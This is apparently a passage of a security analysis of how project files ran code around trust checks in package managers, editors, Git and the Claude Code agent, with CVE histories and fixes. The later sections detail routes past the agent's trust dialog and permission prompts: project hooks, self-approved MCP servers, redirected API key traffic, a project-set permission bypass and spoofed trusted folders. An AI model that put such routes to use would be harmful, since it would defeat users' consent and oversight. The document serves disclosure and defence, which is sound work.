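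Besides targeting npm, the worm had code for infecting packages on RubyGems, the package registry for Ruby, according to both Likhith and Snyk. There it used `extconf.rb`, a Ruby program that prepares a package's native parts for compilation. RubyGems runs this program during installation and has no list where users can approve it for only some packages.

### Go checked compiler options one at a time

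The Go programming language has a stricter rule that building a downloaded package should compile its code but not run it. A user who wants to run the code has to request that explicitly, for example with `go run` or `go test`.

The difficulty comes from cgo, which lets a Go package include C code. The package can specify options for the C compiler and for the linker, which joins compiled pieces into a finished program. Go's developers did not write the compiler or the linker, and some options make these tools load and run other code.

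CVE-2018-6574 let a Go package run an attacker's code through compiler options. The C compilers GCC and Clang accept plugins, which are libraries that the compiler loads and runs while it works. An attacker could put a plugin in a package and name it in those options. At that time, `go get` both downloaded and built a package, so a developer who only meant to download it also ran the plugin. In February 2018, Go's developers responded with an allowlist that permitted common options, such as those that define a constant or link an ordinary library, and refused all others.

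The first list of allowed options was too short and broke legitimate packages. Their developers complained, and Go's developers added the missing options. Saltzer and Schroeder expected a mechanism based on permission to fail in this way. The list was also too permissive in places, and nobody noticed those mistakes until a researcher looked for them.

In CVE-2020-28367, Go's allowlist let a package use the C compiler's `-Wp` option to define a constant, but did not forbid commas in the constant's value. `-Wp` passes a comma-separated list of options to an earlier stage of compilation, so an attacker could add a comma and then an option that the allowlist would have refused on its own. In CVE-2023-29404, Go treated the value after some options as optional when it was required. Go and the linker could therefore split the same arguments into options differently, which let a forbidden option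 through.

CVE-2024-24787 affected only Apple computers. Programmers link a library by writing `-l` followed directly by its name, and Go's allowlist permitted this for almost any name. Apple's linker also has an option called `-lto_library`, which loads a library that helps optimize the program. Go's check treated this option as a request to link a library called `to_library`, so an attacker could use it to make the linker load a library from the package and run its code during `go build`. Go's developers kept the general rule for `-l` and added an exception that rejects `-lto_library`.

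In all three cases the option went through the check, which wrongly approved it. An allowlist that refused every option would have stopped them.

It would not have stopped two other attacks from the same period. When cgo processes a package, it generates Go files that can contain special comments that pass options to the linker. The attack in CVE-2020-28366 used a compiled file with a function name that contained a line break and further text. cgo copied the name into a generated file, where the extra text became a special comment, and its options reached the linker without going through the allowlist. Go's developers made cgo reject such names and began checking the options in generated files against the existing rules.

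CVE-2023-39323 let an attacker use the same comments in a handwritten file. Go accepts them only in files that cgo generated, and it recognized those files by name. But a `//line` comment changes the file name that appears in error messages, and an attacker could use one to make a handwritten file pass for a generated one. The vulnerability was hard to exploit because the `//line` comment needed the file's full path on the victim's disk.

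Go's developers therefore had to correct the allowlist when it misread an option and extend the checks when an option reached the compiler or linker another way. Neither repair does much to prevent the other kind of mistake. Misreadings are also likely to recur, because the allowlist has to match how several compilers and linkers interpret the same text, and their maintainers can add options at any time.

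Still, Go controls far more than node-gyp does. An attacker using a Go package has to find an option that Go's developers overlooked, while one using an npm package can name a script in the package as the compiler.

### Python packages that could replace part of the installer

Python packages come in two main forms. A *source distribution* contains source code and build instructions, which pip, Python's standard package installer, must run to install the package. A *wheel* is already built, so pip normally only copies its files into place. A 2012 complaint in pip's issue tracker was titled "pip should not execute arbitrary code from the Internet", but pip still runs build code by default. Users can set `--only-binary :all:` to make pip refuse source distributions, and use `--no-binary` to exempt a particular package.

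This works well against build code, because a wheel has no command for pip to run during installation. However, pip is itself a Python package, usually kept in the same folder as the packages it installs. pip issue 13079 described how a wheel could include a file with the same name and location as one of pip's own, which pip would then overwrite. pip loaded its code for checking for a newer version of itself only at the end of an installation, so if a wheel had replaced that code, pip ran the attacker's version.

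The attack has the same two stages as the one on npm's Git setting, and refusing source distributions blocked neither stage. vlt had a similar weakness, but an attacker there needed a faulty filter to write outside the package's folder, whereas this attack only needed a wheel to install its files in the usual place.

pip 25.0 fixed this by loading the update check before it installs anything, so that pip already has the genuine code in memory when the wheel's files arrive. This protects the current installation. It doesn't stop a wheel from replacing pip's files, and the next time the user runs pip, it will load whatever is there.

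If `--only-binary` is supposed to prevent packages from running code during their own installation, pip 25.0 closed the known gap. A user who expects to install a wheel, inspect it and remove it without running any of its code is still exposed, because uninstalling it with pip runs pip.

### Cargo has no check to bypass

Cargo, the package manager and build tool for Rust, lets a dependency run code in two ways when a developer compiles a project. The dependency can include a *build script*, a Rust program that Cargo compiles and runs before it compiles the rest of the package. It can also provide *procedural macros*, code that generates other code. The Rust compiler runs these inside its own process every time it compiles something that uses them. Both run with the developer's full permissions.

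A package's author can turn off its build script with a line in the package's settings, but people who depend on the package cannot. Cargo has no option to disable procedural macros, and unlike some build systems, it doesn't sandbox build scripts or procedural macros. Rust developers have had proposals open for a build script sandbox since July 2018 and for an allowlist since April 2024, but Cargo has adopted neither. Tools such as cargo-vet can show a reviewer which packages have build scripts, but they don't stop the scripts from running.

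By the formula in the first section, Cargo has the fault too, because C is empty and P(e) − C therefore contains every path. But MITRE's word for the check, *missing*, fits better, because nobody who builds a Rust project has refused a build script and then had the same code run some other way. A developer who knows how Cargo works will not compile a stranger's project on a machine that holds important credentials. npm users who relied on a scanner had less reason to be careful, because the scanner had marked the package as safe.

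The 2024 proposal would give Cargo an allowlist of build scripts. If the allowlist didn't cover procedural macros, an attacker could move the same code from a build script into a macro, and Cargo would have the fault that npm's scanners had.

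## Editors that ran project commands before or around their trust checks

A developer who would never compile a stranger's project will usually still open it in an editor to read the code. But some editors run commands specified in the files they open.

Vim, a text editor common on Linux and other Unix-like systems, supports *modelines*, which are lines near the start or end of a text file that set Vim's options for that file, such as tab width. Modelines give whoever wrote the file some control over the reader's editor.

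### How Vim restricted modelines

The Vim manual, excerpted in AlmaLinux's *Resolves*, a Linux security patch, explains that modelines support only the `set` command because "somebody might create a Trojan horse text file with modelines". But setting an option can be enough to run code, because some options hold expressions that Vim evaluates, for example to work out how far to indent a line.

Vim evaluates these expressions in a restricted mode it calls the sandbox. This is weaker than an operating system sandbox because Vim itself has to block commands with side effects, and its developers have to add that check to each command.

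In CVE-2019-12735, Vim's developers had failed to block the `:source!` command in the sandbox. This command reads a file and carries out its contents as if the user had typed them. According to the discoverer's advisory on Exploit-DB, a modeline could use the command inside the sandbox, and Vim would run the "typed" commands after leaving the sandbox. A victim only had to open a text file. SC Magazine's *Vim and Neovim developers fix RCE flaw caused by failed sandbox check* gives a severity score of 8.6 out of 10 and notes that modelines were on by default. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2019-12735*, the fix makes `:source!` check whether Vim is in the sandbox.

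This was an alternate path. Even if the sandbox check had refused every command that went through it, `:source!` would still have run.

### Three more escapes in 2026

By 2026 Vim had a second layer of protection. Its developers could flag an option so that modelines could never set it, or could set it only if the user had turned on `modelineexpr`, which permits expressions in modelines. They had to add these flags to each option by hand.

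In March 2026, attackers could get through both layers. Vim's maintainer, Brabandt (2026), explains in *Vim tabpanel modeline escape affects Vim < 9.2.0272* that the `tabpanel` option accepted expressions, as `statusline` and `tabline` did, but lacked their flag. Vim still evaluated the expression in the sandbox. The sandbox blocked `:autocmd`, which schedules a command for a later event in the editor, but not `autocmd_add()`, a function that does the same thing. An attacker could therefore use `autocmd_add()` to schedule a command that ran once Vim had left the sandbox.

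Calif (2026), a security research company, reports that it found this vulnerability on 28 March with help from the AI model Claude, and that Vim's developers released a fix two days later. Brabandt's advisory credits someone else, so more than one person may have found it.

Another advisory, Brabandt's *Vim modeline bypass via various options affects Vim < 9.2.0276* (2026), followed the next day. Three more options lacked the flag, and `mapset()`, a function that assigns actions to keys, did not check for the sandbox. An earlier patch had let one of the options, `complete`, call functions. An older option, `completefunc`, could already do this and had a flag to keep it out of modelines, but nobody had added one to `complete`. Brabandt's *patch 9.2.0276* (2026) added the missing flag to the three options and blocked `mapset()` in the restricted mode.

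The third escape used Vim's `path` option, which lists the folders that the `:find` command searches. Brabandt (2026), in *OS Command Injection via 'path' completion affects Vim < 9.2.0435*, describes how a modeline could put a shell command in that list. Vim ran the command when the user pressed Tab to complete a file name.

| Fixed in | What lacked a restriction | When the attacker's command ran |
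|---|---|---|
| Vim 8.1.1365 (2019) | The `:source!` command | After Vim left the sandbox |
| Vim 9.2.0272 (March 2026) | The `tabpanel` option and `autocmd_add()` | On a later event in the editor |
| Vim 9.2.0276 (March 2026) | The `complete`, `guitabtooltip` and `printheader` options and `mapset()` | On a later completion or key press |
| Vim 9.2.0435 (May 2026) | The `path` option and completion for `:find` | When the user pressed Tab |

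In all four cases, the missing restriction let a modeline store a command that ran later, outside the sandbox, when Vim no longer treated it as untrusted. Saltzer and Schroeder require a dependable way to identify the source of every request. To meet that requirement, Vim would have had to track where each stored command came from.

### Vim changes to an allowlist

After the two March advisories, *Modelines cause too many issues* (Brabandt, 2026) proposed turning modelines off by default. Debian, a Linux distribution, had done this in its own Vim packages for 20 years. But another participant in the discussion, MURAOKA Taro, expected that many users would turn modelines back on and lose the protection. He suggested that Vim accept only the modeline options its developers had marked as safe. Wheeler (2026) also wanted to limit the values of those options, since there is no good reason for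 a stranger's file to set a tab width of 250.

Vim 9.2.0350 introduced `modelinestrict`, which is on by default and lets modelines set only a fixed list of options. The list did not include `path`, so this default already prevented modelines from setting it when Brabandt published the May vulnerability.

Vim's `modelinestrict` option also broke some harmless modelines. In *modelinestrict is too strict and hardcoded*, Landry could not understand why his file's `foldmarker` setting, which controls how Vim finds sections to collapse, had stopped working. There was no error message because Vim skips forbidden options silently. Brabandt's *patch 9.2.0465* (2026) added `foldmarker` to the list of allowed options on 10 May. Go's developers received similar complaints when they introduced an allowlist of compiler options.

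### What Workspace Trust disables

Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, can do much more with a project than Vim can with a text file. It builds and debugs programs and runs extensions written by other people. Version 1.57 introduced Workspace Trust, which lets the user decide once whether to trust a whole folder.

Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* explains that the editor opens an untrusted folder in Restricted Mode, which blocks AI agents, debugging, and *tasks* (commands a project defines for jobs such as building). Restricted Mode also blocks the terminal by default, because a shell can run code from the folder it starts in. It ignores risky settings stored in the project, such as those that name programs for the editor to run.

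Visual Studio Code used to show a trust dialog when somebody opened a new folder. It now opens the folder in Restricted Mode and shows a banner, so users who ignore it stay protected. But trust in a folder extends to its subfolders, so someone who trusts their downloads folder also trusts every archive they later unpack there.

Extensions are harder to control because the editor cannot work out for itself which ones are safe. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust Extension Guide* asks their authors to declare one of three values:

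- `true`: the extension runs normally in Restricted Mode.
- `false`: it stays off until the user trusts the folder.
- `limited`: it runs, but its author has to turn off the risky features.

An extension author who chooses `limited` can also list settings that a project could abuse. In Restricted Mode, the editor ignores the project's values for those settings and gives the extension only the user's values.

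If an extension's author declares nothing, Visual Studio Code disables the extension in Restricted Mode, while Theia, another development environment that accepts Visual Studio Code extensions, loads it. Visual Studio Code's behavior follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, but the extension still runs if its author wrongly declares `true`.

### How opening a folder ran a program through Git

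Microsoft made that mistake with its own Git extension, which comes with the editor and is on by default. The extension declared `true`. Sonar, which makes code-analysis tools, recorded the programs Visual Studio Code started when somebody opened a folder, and found that the extension ran Git several times before the trust prompt appeared. It did this so that the editor could show useful information immediately. One of the commands was `git status`, which lists changed files.

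`git status` can run a program named in a repository's own settings, even though the command is only meant to produce a report. Git reads settings from three places: the system configuration, the user's configuration, and the repository's `.git/config` file, which overrides the other two. One setting, `core.fsmonitor`, names a program that both `git status` and `git diff` run to find out which files have changed.

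An attacker could therefore name a malicious program in a repository's settings, pack the repository into an archive and send it to a developer. This is what happened when she unpacked the archive and opened the folder:

```
editor → trust check → tasks, debugging, project settings
editor → Git → core.fsmonitor in the repository → attacker's program
```

In CVE-2021-43891, the trust check was on the first route, but the attack used the second. The attack needed an archive or some other copy of the whole folder, because `git clone` does not copy the sender's `.git/config`. Koi's attack on npm did not have this limit because it used an `.npmrc` file, which Git copies along with the project's other files.

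If the check is the user's decision, this was an alternate path, because the program would still run even if she refused to trust any folder. If the check is instead the editor's rule for loading extensions, the editor did apply it but got the wrong result because the rule relied on an incorrect declaration.

Microsoft fixed the declaration so that the Git extension works only in trusted folders. The editor now does not run `git status` in a repository until the user trusts it. Turning off `core.fsmonitor` alone might not have been enough. Sonar argued that other settings can also make Git run commands and that a list of safe ones would be very hard to draw up. A vulnerability in GitHub Desktop, a program for managing repositories, supports this, because the attack used Git's filters. The drawback of Microsoft's fix is that users see no Git information while deciding whether to trust a project.

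### What the official records confirm

Microsoft's public description of CVE-2021-43891, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2021-43891* (2021), reads only "Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability" and does not mention Git. However, Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-43891* supports Sonar's account by linking the vulnerability to the same code change that Sonar identified.

The sources differ slightly on which version fixed the vulnerability. Visual Studio Code's *November 2021 (version 1.63)* (2021) describes 1.63.1 as the security update, and Tenable's *Security Update for Microsoft Visual Studio Code (December 2021)* also treats that version as safe. INCIBE lists all versions before 1.63.2 as vulnerable, and Sonar gives both 1.63.1 and 1.63.2.

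It was also Microsoft's second fix in this area within half a year. Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-34528* (2021), from July, described a vulnerability that could let an attacker run code when someone used Git in untrusted folders.

The JetBrains case is less certain. Sonar reports that the same Git attack worked on IntelliJ IDEA and several related JetBrains editors. It says that JetBrains fixed this in version 2021.3.1 by making Git wait for the user's trust, and that the vulnerability is CVE-2022-24346. But JetBrains (2022) describes that CVE as a problem with right-to-left override characters, which make text appear in a different order from the one the computer reads. Its bulletin gives the same fixed version as Sonar but does not mention Git.

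The entry above CVE-2022-24346, CVE-2022-24345, fits Sonar's description better because it covers IntelliJ IDEA running code without the user's permission when somebody opened a project. But JetBrains lists that flaw as fixed in 2021.2.4. Sonar may have given the wrong number, or JetBrains may have grouped the Git problem with others. The bulletin alone isn't enough to tell which, so CVE-2022-24346 is weak evidence for the Git attack.

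Sonar's article is also inconsistent about what the attack bypassed. It lists JetBrains among the editors whose trust feature failed, but also says that feature was introduced in 2021.3.1, the version that fixed the flaw. If the second statement is right, older versions had no trust check for the Git attack to bypass.

### Why the editor's authors could miss it

Visual Studio Code's developers had a rule for project settings that could name a program, but it covers only the editor's own settings. `core.fsmonitor` is a Git setting, so it could never appear in an extension's list of restricted settings. Someone could review every line of the Git extension and find only an ordinary request for a list of changed files.

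Extension authors following the current guide have to consider whether their extension treats anything in the folder as code. The Git extension does, but an author would have to know Git's settings to see why. Git's manual documents `core.fsmonitor`, and Sonar noticed the setting while reading it. The answer can also depend on which implementation of Git the editor uses. Sonar points out that JGit may not support the setting.

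Other tools had the same problem. Many developers use a command prompt that runs Git each time they enter a folder to check for uncommitted changes, so entering a malicious folder could be enough to run the attacker's program. GitHub's Atom editor, which had no trust feature, was also vulnerable, and GitHub decided to accept the risk.

The same route appeared in other tools after Sonar's article. The code editor Zed has a Restricted Mode, which Zed says blocks project settings, tasks and debug configurations. But according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-44465*, Zed before version 0.227.1 ran the `core.fsmonitor` program when a user opened a folder in untrusted mode. Vulners is an aggregator, so the Zed details deserve some caution, but the case closely matches Visual Studio Code's. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, had the same Git problem.

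Calif also found that opening a file in the text editor GNU Emacs could run code through Git. The community newsletter *2026-04-06 Emacs news* (2026) described this as more of a Git issue than an Emacs one. Git's maintainers had already told Sonar that Git will always have potentially dangerous features that a local repository can use, and that users' expectations have to change. Sonar's *Visual Studio Code Security* notes that no standard threat model sets out what people can expect from developer tools. Without one, an editor's developers can blame Git for running the code, and Git's developers can blame the editor for running Git in a folder that came from a stranger.

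The editor's developers are in a better position than Git's to repair the fault, because only the editor tracks whether the user has agreed to trust the folder. Git's side does have a good argument for keeping these settings, since many projects rely on them.

### Git's ownership check

In April 2022, Git's developers added a check on repositories to fix a related vulnerability, CVE-2022-24765. When somebody runs Git in a folder that isn't a repository, Git looks for one in the folders above it. On a shared computer, another user may be able to create a repository there. According to the message accompanying the fix, every logged-in user of a Windows machine can write to `C:\` by default. An attacker could put a repository there and wait for a colleague to run Git in a folder below. Git would then read the attacker's settings and run the program named in them.

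Git now refuses to use a repository if someone else owns its top-level folder. People who share repositories can list exceptions in the `safe.directory` setting. Git ignores this setting in a repository's own configuration, so a malicious repository can't exempt itself. This avoids the two-stage problem in Saltzer and Schroeder's O'Hara example.

Arenas Belón (2022), in *setup*, explains that the first version of the ownership check did not cover the `.git` folder itself, or a file that can replace that folder and point to a repository elsewhere. His change added both.

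Even the complete check does not protect a developer who unpacks a malicious archive, because she owns the extracted files. The owner matches the current user, so Git reads the attacker's settings. Maitin-Shepard (2022) raised this objection on Git's mailing list in *Limitations of ownership checking fox for CVE-2022-24765*. He wanted a `--safe` option for running commands such as `git status` in an untrusted repository. Bjarmason (2022) replied under the same title that Git's developers had long known about the archive problem and that the new CVE was subtly different.

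The archive attack goes through the ownership check, since a check that refused every repository would stop it. The check correctly finds that the user owns the folder, but owning a folder unpacked from an archive doesn't show who wrote its settings.

Maitin-Shepard also warned against turning off only `core.fsmonitor`, because that would not block similar settings that people discovered or added later. Sonar gave the same reason for keeping Git out of untrusted folders altogether.

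An attacker can also deliver the settings through `git clone`. A *bare repository* keeps its settings directly in its main folder instead of in `.git`, so an attacker can put one inside an ordinary project as a normal subfolder. `git clone` then copies it, and the settings take effect if the victim, or a tool acting for her, runs Git in that subfolder. Grith, a security vendor, credits the researcher Justin Steven with describing this in 2022. That October, Git 2.38.0 added a defensive setting called `safe.bareRepository`. When set to `explicit`, it makes Git ignore bare repositories unless the user names one directly. Git's documentation (2022) recommends this value for people who don't use bare repositories, but Git's developers did not make it the default.

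## How project files ran commands in Claude Code before the user agreed

Claude Code is Anthropic's command-line AI coding agent. A developer starts it in a project folder and describes what she wants, and it reads the code, edits files and runs shell commands. It has two main checks against a hostile project. At startup, a trust dialog asks whether she trusts the folder. Later, Claude Code asks for her approval before it runs a shell command that the model has chosen. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported about a dozen ways for a project's own files to get past one or both checks. Most relied on work that Claude Code did before the user had answered the trust dialog.

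### What Claude Code did before the dialog

The affected versions started up roughly like this:

```
read project settings → run helper commands → contact the server → show the trust dialog
```

Researchers watched different versions, so this order is a composite, and no single version necessarily took every step.

The project settings are in `.claude/settings.json`. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), a report for the security company Check Point, explains that the file lets a team share one configuration, because everybody who clones the project gets it. Anyone who can commit to the project can change the file. It could define hooks, approve MCP servers and set environment variables, which are named values that programs look up as they run.

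The helper commands collected facts about the folder, mostly by running Git. Claude Code then contacted Anthropic's server to set up the session, and its requests seemed to include file names and recent commit messages. So even if the project was harmless, some information about the folder left the machine before the user had said whether she trusted it.

Presumably Anthropic's developers wanted the session to be ready as soon as the user answered. Visual Studio Code's Git extension ran Git early for much the same reason. But Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that every access needs a check explicitly covers initialization, and Claude Code acted on a stranger's files before its check appeared.

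### Hooks ran without the prompt for shell commands

Check Point reported its first finding to Anthropic on 21 July 2025. Hooks were a recent feature at the time. Teams use them, for example, to reformat a file after each edit or to block changes to sensitive folders.

Donenfeld and Vanunu wrote a project with a hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session. When they ran `claude` in the folder, they read in the trust dialog that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", which they took to mean that another prompt would follow. They chose "Yes, proceed", and the calculator opened immediately. If the model had proposed the same command, the harness would have shown it to them before running it.

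The hook bypassed the prompt for shell commands, since it would have run even if the harness had blocked everything the model proposed. But it ran only after the user accepted the trust dialog, so whether she had agreed to the hook depended on the information in the dialog.

Anthropic acknowledged in its advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), that the trust dialog did not make clear that "Yes, proceed" would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without further confirmation. Version 1.0.87 had a clearer warning. Anthropic describes no change to the hooks themselves, so the fix extended the trust dialog to the hooks by telling users that their answer covered them.

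This kind of fix stops working when the warning's wording changes. *TrustFall* (Sergey, 2026), a report for the security company Adversa AI, shows that version 2.1 of Claude Code replaced a detailed warning about MCP servers with a shorter, general one.

### A project could approve its own MCP servers

The improved dialog also warned about commands in `.mcp.json`, the file where a project defines its MCP servers. Donenfeld and Vanunu thought this warning would make it much harder to trick a user into accepting, so they looked for a way to run a command without the user answering the dialog.

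They found two settings that approve servers defined in the project's `.mcp.json`. `enableAllProjectMcpServers` approves all of them, and `enabledMcpjsonServers` approves the ones it names. Both save a team from approving the same servers on each machine. Both also worked from the project's own settings file, so whoever defined a server could also approve it.

With either setting in place, the server's command ran as soon as they typed `claude`. The calculator opened on top of the trust dialog before they had answered it. Presumably the harness held back only servers that lacked approval, and this one already had it.

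The attack has the same two stages as Saltzer and Schroeder's O'Hara example. The project first writes an approval and then uses it. The harness treated an approval from the project the same as one from the user.

Check Point reported this vulnerability (CVE-2025-59536) on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic had a fix by 22 September. Version 1.0.111 includes the fix. According to Donenfeld and Vanunu, MCP servers now cannot start before the user approves, even if the project contains either setting. The settings still took effect once the user had trusted the folder, as described in the next section.

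Secondary accounts often mix up the records for hooks and MCP servers. Checkmarx's *Last Week in AppSec for 26. February 2026* (2026) discusses both under two CVEs, the standard public identifiers for vulnerabilities. It describes one of them, CVE-2026-21852, as an MCP problem, but that number belongs to the API key leak described below. The Hacker News' *Claude Code Flaws Allow Remote Code Execution and API Key Exfiltration* (2026) correctly says that the July hooks finding has no CVE. Anthropic published it only under the advisory number GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6.

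Anthropic's wording probably contributed to the confusion. The advisory in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) describes a bug that let code in a project run before the user accepted the dialog. That description would fit both hooks and MCP servers, but the advisory mentions neither. Donenfeld and Vanunu, who reported the bug, linked it to MCP servers.

### The API key was sent before the user answered

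Check Point's third finding began as an attempt to watch Claude Code's network traffic. The environment variable `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` holds the address of the server Claude Code sends requests to. Donenfeld and Vanunu pointed it at a recording program on their own machine and started a session. Before they had responded to the trust dialog, the program recorded several requests, each containing their full API key. An API key identifies an Anthropic customer and lets whoever holds it run up charges.

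A project could set the same variable in its settings file. If an attacker set it to his own server's address, Claude Code would send him the victim's key while the dialog was still on her screen.

This attack sends a credential to an outside server, which is the effect being guarded against, without running any command from the project. Anthropic could therefore have put every hook, helper and MCP server behind the dialog and still left this path open.

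A stolen key could expose more than one developer's account. Anthropic's customers can group API keys in a *workspace*, where all the keys share the same stored files. The service allows downloads only of files that Claude's tools have created, so Donenfeld and Vanunu could not directly download a file that somebody had uploaded. Instead, they asked Claude to copy the file with its code execution tool and then downloaded the copy, which was identical to the original.

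This looks like a small instance of the same fault, since one way of getting a file is restricted and another is not. But they regarded the restriction as a design choice, not a security boundary, because anyone who can upload to a workspace normally has access to the originals. By the definition in the first section, it is a fault only if Anthropic meant the restriction to keep the contents from people who hold a key.

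The Hacker News gives the key-theft vulnerability a severity of 5.3 out of 10, and 8.7 to each of Check Point's other findings. Donenfeld and Vanunu stress that a stolen key can affect a whole team, while running code compromises a single developer's machine. But an attacker who can run commands as the developer can usually steal the key too, so the lower score seems reasonable.

Sources disagree about the fix. Donenfeld and Vanunu report that Claude Code now waits for the user's consent before any network operation. According to Sergey's summary, Anthropic instead blocked the setting from project files. A project could still redirect a user's requests after she accepts the dialog under the first account, but not under the second.

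Anthropic's advisory can't fully settle this because it describes the fault but not the repair. In GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), Anthropic explains that the fault was one of timing, with Claude Code sending requests "before showing the trust prompt". That fits Check Point's account better, and Check Point worked with Anthropic on the repairs, but Anthropic may have done both.

NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions before 2.0.65 as affected. Check Point dates the fix to 28 December 2025 and The Hacker News to January 2026. Both dates look too late for that version, because Sonar reports that Anthropic had patched other problems in version 2.0.71 by 16 December, and 2.0.65 presumably came out earlier. Check Point's date may be the day Anthropic closed the report.

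### Helper commands that trusted the project's configuration

The helper commands were easier to overlook than hooks because Anthropic's developers had chosen them and they only retrieved information. But the project could still influence what those commands ran.

One of these commands checked the version number of Yarn, another package manager for JavaScript. Yarn reads the configuration in the current folder before it returns the number, and that configuration can load plugins or name a different copy of Yarn to run. Checking the version could therefore run the project's code, as it does in Tarn. Claude Code 1.0.39 fixed the vulnerability, according to Anthropic's advisory in GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025). The attack required Yarn 3.0 or above, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025). The same researchers also reported the vulnerability described in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59828*, which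 concerns plugins that certain versions of Yarn load automatically.

Another helper looked up the user's email address in Git's configuration and inserted it into a shell command. Claude Code had not marked the value as plain text, so if an attacker replaced the address in the repository's own configuration with shell code, the shell ran it. OSV's *GHSA-j4h9-wv2m-wrf7* (2025) credits NVIDIA's AI Red Team with the discovery. In version 1.0.105, Anthropic stopped building commands from untrusted configuration and began validating the values.

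That repair fixed how Claude Code used the address, but version 2.0.50 still requested the address from Git before the dialog appeared.

### Other Git commands remained after the first repair

In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Nizry, a researcher at Sonar, describes how he logged the files that Claude Code opened and the commands it ran before the trust dialog. Sonar had found the Git vulnerability in Visual Studio Code four years earlier, and Nizry recognized one of the commands, `git status`, which runs the program named in `core.fsmonitor`.

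In version 2.0.34, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running `git status` before the user accepted the dialog. But Nizry found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before that point. These commands looked up the address of the project's remote repository, the user's email, whether the folder was a repository, which files recent commits had changed, and *worktrees* (extra working folders attached to the same repository).

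None of these runs `core.fsmonitor` the way `git status` does, so Nizry looked for another setting. He focused on `git log`, the command that listed changed files.

- Git can send long output to a program called a pager, and a repository can name that program. This failed because Git starts a pager only in an interactive terminal, and Claude Code was capturing the output itself.
- A repository can also name an external program for comparing files. This failed because `git log` uses such programs only when the caller requests them, and Claude Code had asked for file names without their contents.
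- A repository can tell `git log` to verify the signatures on commits, and can name the program that verifies them. This worked.

The attack needed at least one commit that appeared to have a signature, so an empty project would not work. Nizry copied a popular public repository and added the settings to it.

The two unsuccessful attempts failed because of details in how Claude Code happened to call Git. Those details weren't intended as protection, and a developer who later wanted to show file contents at startup could have removed one without realizing that it blocked an attack. To approve the five commands one at a time, a reviewer would have needed to know how every Git setting affects each of them.

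For the Git attacks, as with Visual Studio Code, the victim had to receive the malicious project's whole folder, for example as an archive. Nizry writes that cloning or downloading the project was enough, but cloning would not have worked for these attacks. It did work for the next two, which used Claude Code's own settings file.

### An authentication script and early hooks

Some companies don't want to keep an API key in a file, so Claude Code has an `apiKeyHelper` setting, which names a script to run for authentication. Claude Code ran this script at startup, before the dialog. It accepted the setting from the project, and the project's value took precedence over the user's own.

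Nizry also found that a project's hook could run before the dialog. In Check Point's test, the hook had waited for the user's answer, but the two tests used different events and probably different versions of Claude Code, so the cause of the difference is unclear. The improved warning in version 1.0.87 could not have helped against Nizry's hook, which ran before the user could respond.

Version 2.0.71 fixed the remaining Git attack and the problems with the authentication script and the early hooks. Nizry describes a general fix in which Anthropic made the features that execute commands or load potentially dangerous settings run only after the user consents.

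People who follow only the official records may not know about any of this. Corgea's *@anthropic-ai/claude-code* lists 27 advisories for the program. Eight are about the trust dialog or startup, but none of their titles matches Sonar's findings.

### A setting that skipped the dialog

Making risky actions wait for the trust dialog works only if the dialog appears. Claude Code's permission modes determine how often it asks for approval, and the `bypassPermissions` mode turns off most of the prompts. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33068 Detail*, versions before 2.1.53 determined the permission mode from the settings files, including the project's, before deciding whether to show the trust dialog.

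A project could therefore request `bypassPermissions` for itself, and Claude Code would skip the dialog without telling the user. The same could happen with Tarn in the first section, which keeps the switch for its prompt in the project's own settings file.

According to Anthropic's advisory, as reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068*, the permissive mode made it easier for a malicious repository to run tools without the user's explicit consent. In the earlier attacks, the harness ran the project's command without involving the model. The permission mode applies to tools that the model calls, so an attacker relying on it would also have to get the model to do something harmful.

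Sergey dates the fix to March 2026 but describes it in two ways. In one table, he says Anthropic blocked the setting in project files. In another, he says the setting is still allowed there, but the user must actively accept a red warning. The second description is more detailed and includes a picture of the warning. His summary of the server-address fix uses the same phrase about blocking the setting, so the inconsistency is a reason to give that summary less weight.

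### A repository that passed for a trusted folder

Claude Code remembers which folders the user has trusted, so the trust dialog doesn't appear every time. Version 2.1.63 introduced a bug in how it checked trust for Git worktrees. A worktree contains a file called `commondir`, which points to the main repository's data, and Claude Code used this file to decide whether a folder was already trusted.

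Claude Code did not validate the contents of the `commondir` file, so an attacker could publish a repository whose `commondir` pointed to a folder the victim had already trusted. Claude Code would then skip the trust dialog and run the repository's hooks. OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026) notes that the attacker had to know or guess the folder's path, which isn't always hard because many developers keep well-known projects in predictable places. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) lists versions 2.1.63 through 2.1.83 as affected, and version 2.1.84 fixed the problem.

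This was a broken check by the always-refusing test, because the hooks would have had to wait for the dialog if Claude Code had treated every folder as untrusted. Bun made a similar mistake with package names. Both programs accepted the attacker's own statement about who he was.

### From blocking single routes to waiting for consent

The table lists the series in order of the version that fixed each problem.

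| Fixed in | Record | What a project could do | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.39 | CVE-2025-65099 | Run code through the Yarn version check | Not stated |
| 1.0.87 | GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6, no CVE | Run a hook without a separate prompt | The dialog's wording |
| 1.0.105 | CVE-2025-59041 | Run a command hidden in an email address | How Claude Code handles the address |
| 1.0.111 | CVE-2025-59536 | Approve and start its own MCP servers | MCP servers wait for consent |
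| 2.0.34 | None listed | Run a program through `git status` | `git status` waits for consent |
| 2.0.65 | CVE-2026-21852 | Redirect requests that contain the API key | Network requests wait for consent, according to Check Point |
| 2.0.71 | None listed | Run code through `git log`, `apiKeyHelper` or hooks | Commands and risky settings wait for consent |
| 2.1.53 | CVE-2026-33068 | Skip the dialog | The setting no longer skips it |
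| 2.1.84 | CVE-2026-40068 | Pass for a trusted folder | Not stated |

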